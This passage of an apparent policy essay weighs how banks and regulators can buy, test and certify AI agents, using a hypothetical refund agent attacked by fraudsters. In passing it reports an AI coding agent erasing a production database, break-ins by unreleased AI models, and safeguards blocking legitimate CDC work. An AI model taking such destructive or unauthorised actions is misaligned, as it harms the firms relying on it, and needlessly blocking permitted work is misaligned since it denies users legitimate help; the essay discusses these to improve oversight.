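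The market for AI agents differs from Akerlof's in that the bank will notice at least some of the wrongful refunds and can switch vendors next year. This correction works for losses the bank can count, but it works badly for false statements that nobody checks and hardly at all for advice to fraudsters.

### Evidence on what buyers pay for

There is little public evidence on whether regulated buyers pay more for tested safety. The most useful data would match the price in each contract with the product's test scores, but contracts are usually confidential. Federal chatbot prices were too low to reveal much.

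Buyers want different things from regulators. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk from vendors' AI. But in its 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association called independent review of model validation "increasingly burdensome" and argued that the lowest-risk models might not need it. A bank can consistently want vendors to disclose more and examiners to demand less, but neither preference shows that it would pay $30,000 more for a safer agent.

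Vendors' spending is slightly better evidence. UiPath and others went through AIUC-1 certification voluntarily, presumably because they expected it to help sales. But a certificate may help mainly by shortening a customer's paperwork.

A large buyer could find out fairly cheaply whether test scores affect what its staff buy. It could ask several vendors to bid, have the same tester attack every product, and record whether staff chose differently after seeing the scores. If they pick the cheapest product anyway, publishing more test results will achieve little.

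### Published pass marks in tenders

An agency could announce the properties it will test and the score a bidder needs, but keep the questions secret. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, came close to proposing this when it asked GSA for objective, testable criteria.

A pass mark of 5% successful attacks would exclude the careless vendor. It would give the careful vendor no reason to improve from 4% to 1%, though, and a formula would do better. In the example, each percentage point of successful attacks costs the bank 500 × 0.01 × $400 = $2,000, so the bank could add that amount to each bid:

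- careful vendor: $130,000 + 4 × $2,000 = $138,000
- careless vendor: $100,000 + 37 × $2,000 = $174,000

The safer agent now wins on price, and every further point is worth $2,000 to its vendor.

The main objection is that vendors will train their products for the test. Secret questions and new attacks reduce this problem, but the buyer has to keep paying for them. The formula also depends on a guess about the number of attacks. At 200 attacks a year instead of 500, each point is worth only $800, and the careless vendor wins by $3,600. That result is correct if the buyer really faces 200 attacks a year, so buyers should record how many they face.

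### Shared test results

In May 2026, the trade groups proposed a "common app", a standard set of information about each vendor that every bank could use. The FDIC has a more ambitious plan for an independent body, probably called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization. Under a July draft described in Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), the body would write standards, have independent assessors evaluate vendors, publish a registry of certified vendors and products, and monitor them after certification. Participation would be voluntary, and banks could still buy from unlisted vendors.

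PYMNTS's *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence* (2026) explains that banks could rely on the certificates for the standardized parts of their checks. Regulators seem willing to allow this, because their proposed third-party guidance would let banks use consortia and standard-setting organizations to help manage risk.

In *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, Mittal (2026) raises the usual objection that a certificate cannot account for the specific risks of two companies working together. This is correct. The refund agent, for example, carries such risks because the bank connects it to its own payment system. This is a reason to divide the testing. A shared tester could attack the agent with a standard refund tool, and each bank could then spend a day testing its own policy and payment connection.

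A bigger worry is that sharing will make process checks even easier. The trade groups want AI to transfer information from vendors' audit reports and security certificates into the common app. The draft for the new body allows for certifying models, but its standards would follow federal expectations for third-party risk, which are mostly about process. Clark Hill also asks whether the body would have the expertise to certify new technology. If the body's standard includes no behavior test, sharing will only help the 400 banks read the same SOC 2 report more efficiently.

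The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) also asked about giving more banks parts of the agency's examination reports on service providers, and about a public database of banks' experiences with those providers, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Such a database could warn a bank that an agent had already failed elsewhere. Banks might hesitate to contribute, since a public report of a successful attack invites more attacks.

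### Retesting after model updates

Bankers agree that testing once is not enough, but many want to replace some early testing with monitoring. Johnson's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* presents the Consumer Bankers Association's argument that, because generative models change continually, banks and supervisors could put more weight on continuous monitoring and on "circuit breakers", which stop a system when something goes wrong. The trade groups likewise argue in their May report that a bank with good monitoring and a tested recovery plan manages risk better than one with extensive validation documents and no plan.

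That comparison is fair, but lengthy documentation is a weak alternative to monitoring. A short test before each update, followed by monitoring, would be better. Johnson also mentions an AI coding agent that reportedly erased a company's production database in nine seconds. A monitor that alerts an employee within a minute would have been too late to prevent the loss.

The contract could require the vendor to offer each new version in a test environment for two weeks, and to keep the old version running until the bank's tests pass. The main objection is that an update sometimes fixes a dangerous flaw, and waiting two weeks for it would be worse than using it untested. An exception for urgent fixes would solve this, if the bank lowers the agent's refund limit until it has run the tests.

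Regulators could support retesting without a new rule. The OCC (2026) describes its framework for examiners as a "living document" that it expects to update regularly. The next edition could suggest that examiners ask for test results from before and after the latest model change. Examiners could not penalize a bank for lacking these results, but the bank would have to tell them so.

### Warranties and liability

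Akerlof suggested guarantees as one remedy for hidden quality. Suppose each vendor promises to repay the bank for every refund lost to an attack. The careless vendor expects to pay out $74,000, so it has to charge at least $174,000, while the careful one can charge $138,000. The bank can choose on price alone, without testing the agents, because each vendor sets its price using what it knows about its own agent.

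GSA backed away from a similar term in its June draft, an unconditional duty to ensure truthful answers, after contractors objected. A bank would meet the same resistance, and a vendor with few competitors can refuse. A small vendor may agree and then go bankrupt after one bad month. Full repayment would also make the bank careless, since it would have little reason to keep the refund limit at $100. If the vendor repaid 80% of the losses, both it and the bank would still have a strong incentive to prevent them.

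Legislators could assign the liability instead. Johnson says nobody has fully settled who is responsible when an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, and compares this to electronic payments before the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Under that law, a customer who promptly reports a stolen debit card loses at most $50. Banks bear most of the remaining loss, which gives them a reason to invest in preventing fraud. A similar rule for AI agents would protect customers and make banks more interested in their vendors' test results, though banks and vendors would still have to bargain over who finally pays.

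### Direct examination under the Bank Service Company Act

The Bank Service Company Act lets federal banking agencies examine companies that provide services to banks. The agencies already use it to examine significant providers, such as those that run banks' core account systems. In its 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association asked them to use it more often when a vendor refuses to give banks the information they need, and to fix any problems at the vendor on behalf of every bank. Banks and financial technology companies made a similar request about core providers in January (Bloomberg Government, *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers*, 2026).

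Regulators have taken up part of this. In September they proposed more oversight of core providers, which they said sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). They have been slower with AI developers. In May, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said regulators were considering how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos model (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*).

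A few companies make the models that most banks use, so a single examination could replace thousands of questionnaires. But the agencies have few examiners to spare, and it is unclear which companies the law covers. The refund agent's vendor serves the bank directly, but the model's developer serves only the vendor. Credit unions would gain nothing at first, because their regulator lacks the power to examine these companies. GAO has recommended since 2015 that Congress consider granting it.

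Even the trade groups do not recommend relying on the act immediately. They suggest that regulators collect banks' reports of uncooperative vendors and announce that repeated refusals may lead to an examination. That threat could persuade a vendor that wants to avoid examiners to cooperate, and it would cost almost nothing.

The trade groups would also require a bank to check only the vendors it has contracts with. This is reasonable for site visits and audits, since the bank has no right to inspect the developer. But if banks stop asking about the developer and regulators don't start, nobody will examine it.

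An examination may not test behavior either. Examiners who visited the refund agent's vendor and read its policies would only repeat the SOC 2 auditor's work. To learn more, they would have to bring someone who can attack the agent, perhaps from CAISI.

### Licensed verifiers, and who pays them

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have licensed private certifiers and given certified developers a defense in some injury lawsuits.

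The obvious objection is that a developer will hire the most lenient certifier. Evidence from other industries supports it.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from a generous rating.

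Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved the seal, and dishonest sites had more to gain from looking honest. A certificate for AI agents could fail in the same way if it is easy to get.

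Changing how certifiers are paid can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

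Pollution readings are simpler than AI tests, since a second person can measure the same chimney. Still, the FDIC's proposed body could copy all three features: vendors would pay into a common fund, the body would choose each vendor's tester, and a second tester would repeat a tenth of the attacks. This would avoid the conflict at AIUC, which tests the same customers it helps to certify. Clark Hill lists the body's long-term funding as an open question, so its founders can still decide how to fund it.

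### Properties that mainly protect other people

The measures discussed so far help most with properties that buyers want for their own benefit, such as resistance to prompt injection and honest entries in the case log. With better information, a bank would be willing to pay for both.

Refusing to help with weapons is different, because the bank would gain nothing from it that it could measure. If a developer could spend another $30,000 per customer to make its model much harder to use for designing weapons, even a free and perfectly accurate test would not persuade the bank to pay for the change. The bank might prefer the model without the extra safeguards, because they sometimes block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude.

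Developers might improve both kinds of safety together, in which case demand for one would also improve the other. The evidence for this is weak, since GLM-5.2 did better on CAISI's hijacking tests than on its misuse tests. A bank that chose GLM-5.2 for its resistance to hijacking would have rewarded the model's developer without making anyone else safer.

Only someone who takes harm to the public into account will pay to prevent it. The federal government could do this as a buyer, and the GSA clause lets it test for safety, but officials would have to give the results weight even when the purchasing agency gains nothing from them. Making developers liable to injured third parties would also cover those that don't sell to the government, although a victim may be unable to prove which model a criminal used. A legal requirement to pass a licensed verifier's test would avoid that problem, because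 it would apply before anyone was hurt.

Some harm also comes from models that nobody has bought. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) stresses that the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, one of them at the AI company Hugging Face, both happened before the models involved were released to the public. Those models had no customers, so no tender or warranty would have applied to them.
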